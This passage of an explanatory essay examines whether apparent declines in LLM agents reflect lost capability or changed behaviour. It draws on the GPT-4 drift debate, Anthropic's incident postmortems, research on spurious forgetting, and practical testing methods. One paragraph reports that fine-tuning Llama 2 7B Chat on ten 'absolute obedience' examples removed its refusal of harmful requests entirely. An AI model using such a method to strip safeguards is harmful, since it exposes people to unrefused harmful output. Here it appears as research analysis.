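In the summer of 2023, many users believed that OpenAI's GPT-4 had got worse, and researchers argued over the case. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the model's March and June versions. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. On 50 easy programming problems, the share of answers that ran as written and passed the tests fell from 52% to 10%.

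Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that a change in behaviour is not the same as a loss of capability. They argued that models acquire their capabilities mainly in the long and expensive initial training, while the fine-tuning that developers regularly repeat affects which capabilities a model displays. In the first version of the study they criticised, every number in the maths test was prime. When they tested 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". They argued that neither version was checking for factors and that only the model's usual guess had changed.

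Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers of their own, and the fall from 84% to 51% comes from that balanced test. Their composites were much easier than Narayanan and Kapoor's. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes and removed any number with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew at random from all the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about 95% of which have a factor below 30. A model that tried a few small factors and otherwise answered "prime" would do well on the easier set and badly on the harder one. So the March version may have had a partial skill that the June version either lost or didn't use.

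The June version more likely failed to use the capability than lost it. An instruction to think step by step raised the March version's accuracy from 60% to 84%, but the June version did not follow the same instruction and answered in about four characters. A decisive test would have made the June version write out the remainder for each possible factor, but neither side ran one. Narayanan and Kapoor were right that the results didn't establish a loss of capability, though the results also didn't establish that the capability had survived.

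The programming results favour Narayanan and Kapoor more clearly. The June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running. After Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the June version answered 70% of the problems correctly, compared with 52% for the March version. There were only 50 problems, so the improvement could be chance, but there is no sign of a decline in programming.

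Formatting problems could also make an improvement look larger than it was. In an agent that searched Wikipedia to answer questions, GPT-4's score rose from 1% in March to 38% in June. In one published example, the March version had found the right answer but written it in a form that the agent's software couldn't read. Part of the rise came from a better fit between the model and that software, so the scores alone would overstate the model's gain in ability.

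Zou himself said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very hard to tell whether the models were getting better or worse in general. Narayanan and Kapoor also accepted that a change in behaviour can hurt users about as much as a loss of capability. If a business's software has stopped working, it helps little to know that the model can still do the task with a different prompt.

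### What developers found when they investigated

Anthropic has published two detailed accounts of declines in its own products, each describing three faults that overlapped in time. In August and September 2025, the faults were in the systems that serve the models. Besides the routing error, Anthropic found a fault that occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and a compiler bug that could discard the most probable next piece of text. Whether the compiler bug appeared depended on unrelated operations, so the same prompt might work once and fail the next time.

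Even at its worst, the routing error affected only a small share of requests, but about 30% of the Claude Code users active in that period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so an engineer who repeated a test ten times in one session might have seen it fail every time or not at all. Repeated runs therefore need separate sessions.

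Comparing providers would have helped an outside customer diagnose these faults. On Amazon's service, the routing error affected at most 0.18% of requests to the same model, and the stray characters never appeared on other companies' platforms. The retailer could have sent its saved cases through two providers, changing the serving system while keeping the model and the harness the same.

In the 2026 case, the three faults were in the harness, and access to the models through Anthropic's API was unaffected. The bug that deleted earlier reasoning is the closest real parallel to the refund agent, although it deleted the model's own reasoning rather than an instruction. Another change, on 4 March, lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. Anthropic's tests had shown only slightly worse results for most tasks, but users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent.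 Less reasoning can hurt many unrelated tasks at once, so this change to the harness could easily have been mistaken for a general loss of capability in the model.

The remaining fault was an instruction to keep messages short. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks without finding any harm. During the investigation, engineers used a wider set of tests and removed lines from the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, to find the effect of each. Both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored 3% lower on one test with the instruction in place. The method is the same as restoring a harness's old settings one at a time, and engineers used it to find an effect too small for most users to identify from their own work.

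In both cases, Anthropic's tests at first missed or failed to reproduce the problems. In 2025 one reason was that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a test that scores only the final result can miss them. In 2026 two unrelated internal experiments hid the reasoning bug. Meanwhile, some customers cancelled their subscriptions or, Fortune (2026) reports, said the company's replies had left them feeling "gaslit". A developer's failure to reproduce a complaint is weak evidence against it when the developer's set-up differs from the customer's.

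### Forgetting and loss of access after fine-tuning

A model's weights may also change. For example, a retailer might fine-tune the model on new examples and make it worse at an old task. Researchers have long called this catastrophic forgetting, but the model may still have the old knowledge. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan found that a different prompt can restore capabilities that seem lost.

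In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested the idea by teaching a model the birthdays, employers and other details of 100,000 invented people, then training it to answer questions about them. Next they trained it on questions about another 20,000 invented people. Within 150 training steps, accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

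To test whether the model had lost the facts, Zheng and colleagues briefly trained a copy of it on half of the original questions and tested the copy on the other half. The copy couldn't infer the missing answers from the ones it was trained on, because one invented person's birthday doesn't reveal another's. A copy made at step 150 still got nearly all of the test questions right, and a copy made at the end of the new training got 96% right. The model had kept almost all the facts but lost the ability to produce them when asked, which the researchers call "spurious forgetting".

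Their safety experiment is less conclusive. Training on ten examples of absolute obedience cut the rate at which Llama 2 7B Chat resisted harmful requests from 100% to 0%, and training on ten examples of refusal brought it back to about 99%. They infer that the original safety training had survived, but refusing is a simple, general response, and ten examples might teach it to a model that never had it. They could have tested this by giving the same brief training to a model without safety training.

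Palit and colleagues studied how the facts become inaccessible. They trained a small model on facts about two groups of invented people, with each group's answers drawn from a separate list, such as a different set of cities. They then taught it about new people whose answers all came from the second list. Recall of the first group collapsed. It partly recovered as training continued, although the model never saw that group again, and later declined slowly.

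To find the cause, they split the change in the model's scores for the possible answers to each old question into two parts:

zₐ(t) − zₐ(0) = c(t) + vₐ(t)

Here zₐ(t) is the set of scores for old fact a after t steps of new training, c(t) is the average change across all the old facts of the same type, and vₐ(t) is the remainder, specific to that fact. Subtracting c(t) removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. Training had shifted the scores for all the old facts towards the new answers together, which hid the facts without mixing them up. The slow decline came from changes to individual facts and was real forgetting.

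A similar result appeared in OLMo 2 1B, a small language model trained on ordinary text. Removing the single strongest direction from the change in each weight matrix restored most of the lost facts, while removing a random direction of the same size did nothing. The strongest direction was the one in which the new facts were expected to jointly push the weights. The edit also weakened recall of the new facts, but it did more than undo the training. Once the model had partly learned the new facts, the edited version remembered more old facts than the unedited model had at the same accuracy on the new ones. This is causal evidence, but only from one small model and one kind of knowledge.

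If fine-tuning left the refund agent unable to recall the arbitrary codes for 400 kinds of product, the retailer could use the method of Zheng and colleagues. The engineer would retrain a copy on 200 of the codes and test it on the other 200. If the copy recalls those too, the model had kept them. The method wouldn't work for the approval rule, because a model can learn a general rule afresh from a few examples.

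Whether a loss of access is a loss of capability depends on what restores the access. If a different prompt is enough, the deployed model could do the task all along. If only retraining or editing the weights helps, no prompt from the retailer will get the right answer, and for practical purposes the deployed model has lost the capability. Even then, the repair may take far less work than teaching the material again.

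### Practical limits on a diagnosis

Many retailers rent their models over the internet, and a provider can update a model without changing its name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The retailer can ask for a dated version where the provider offers one, and can run the same fifty cases every week. The weekly results help to date a decline, though they won't identify its cause, and the engineer can compare that date with the retailer's own changes.

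A weekly test also needs a measure of how much answers vary when the agent hasn't changed. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 an opinion survey, 27% of its answers differed between the March and June versions. When they ran each version twice, the answers differed between runs on 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Random variation therefore doesn't explain most of the 27%.

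In 2023 OpenAI kept old versions of its models for only a few months, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. If the refund agent's old model were no longer available, the engineer could still run the new model in both harnesses, where it would score 89% in the old one and 60% in the new one. Together with the old agent's saved score of 90% on the same cases, these results would be enough to attribute the drop to the new harness. If the old harness were gone too, the engineer couldn't swap either part and would have to rely on the tests of single steps, conversation length and reminders.

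Cost limits the number of runs. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success rate from 90% to 60%, the engineer needs about 30 independent cases per version, but detecting a fall from 90% to 85% takes about 700. A few runs can also use up most of the budget. In one pairing of model and harness in *When Agents Fail*, the most expensive 5% of runs on programming tasks used about 83% of the computing units that providers charge for. Starting each run from a saved point shortly before the payment costs less, but it can't reveal errors that begin earlier.

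Diagnosis is hardest when an agent has several faults at once. Three changes give eight possible combinations, and undoing one change may do little while the others remain. It can even make things worse. In August 2025, Anthropic's engineers removed an old workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. Removing it exposed the compiler bug that it had been masking. When there are too many combinations to test, the engineer can divide the failures by date, provider, model and type of session. The bug that deleted Claude's reasoning affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so comparing idle and continuous sessions would have isolated it even while the lower reasoning effort was affecting both.
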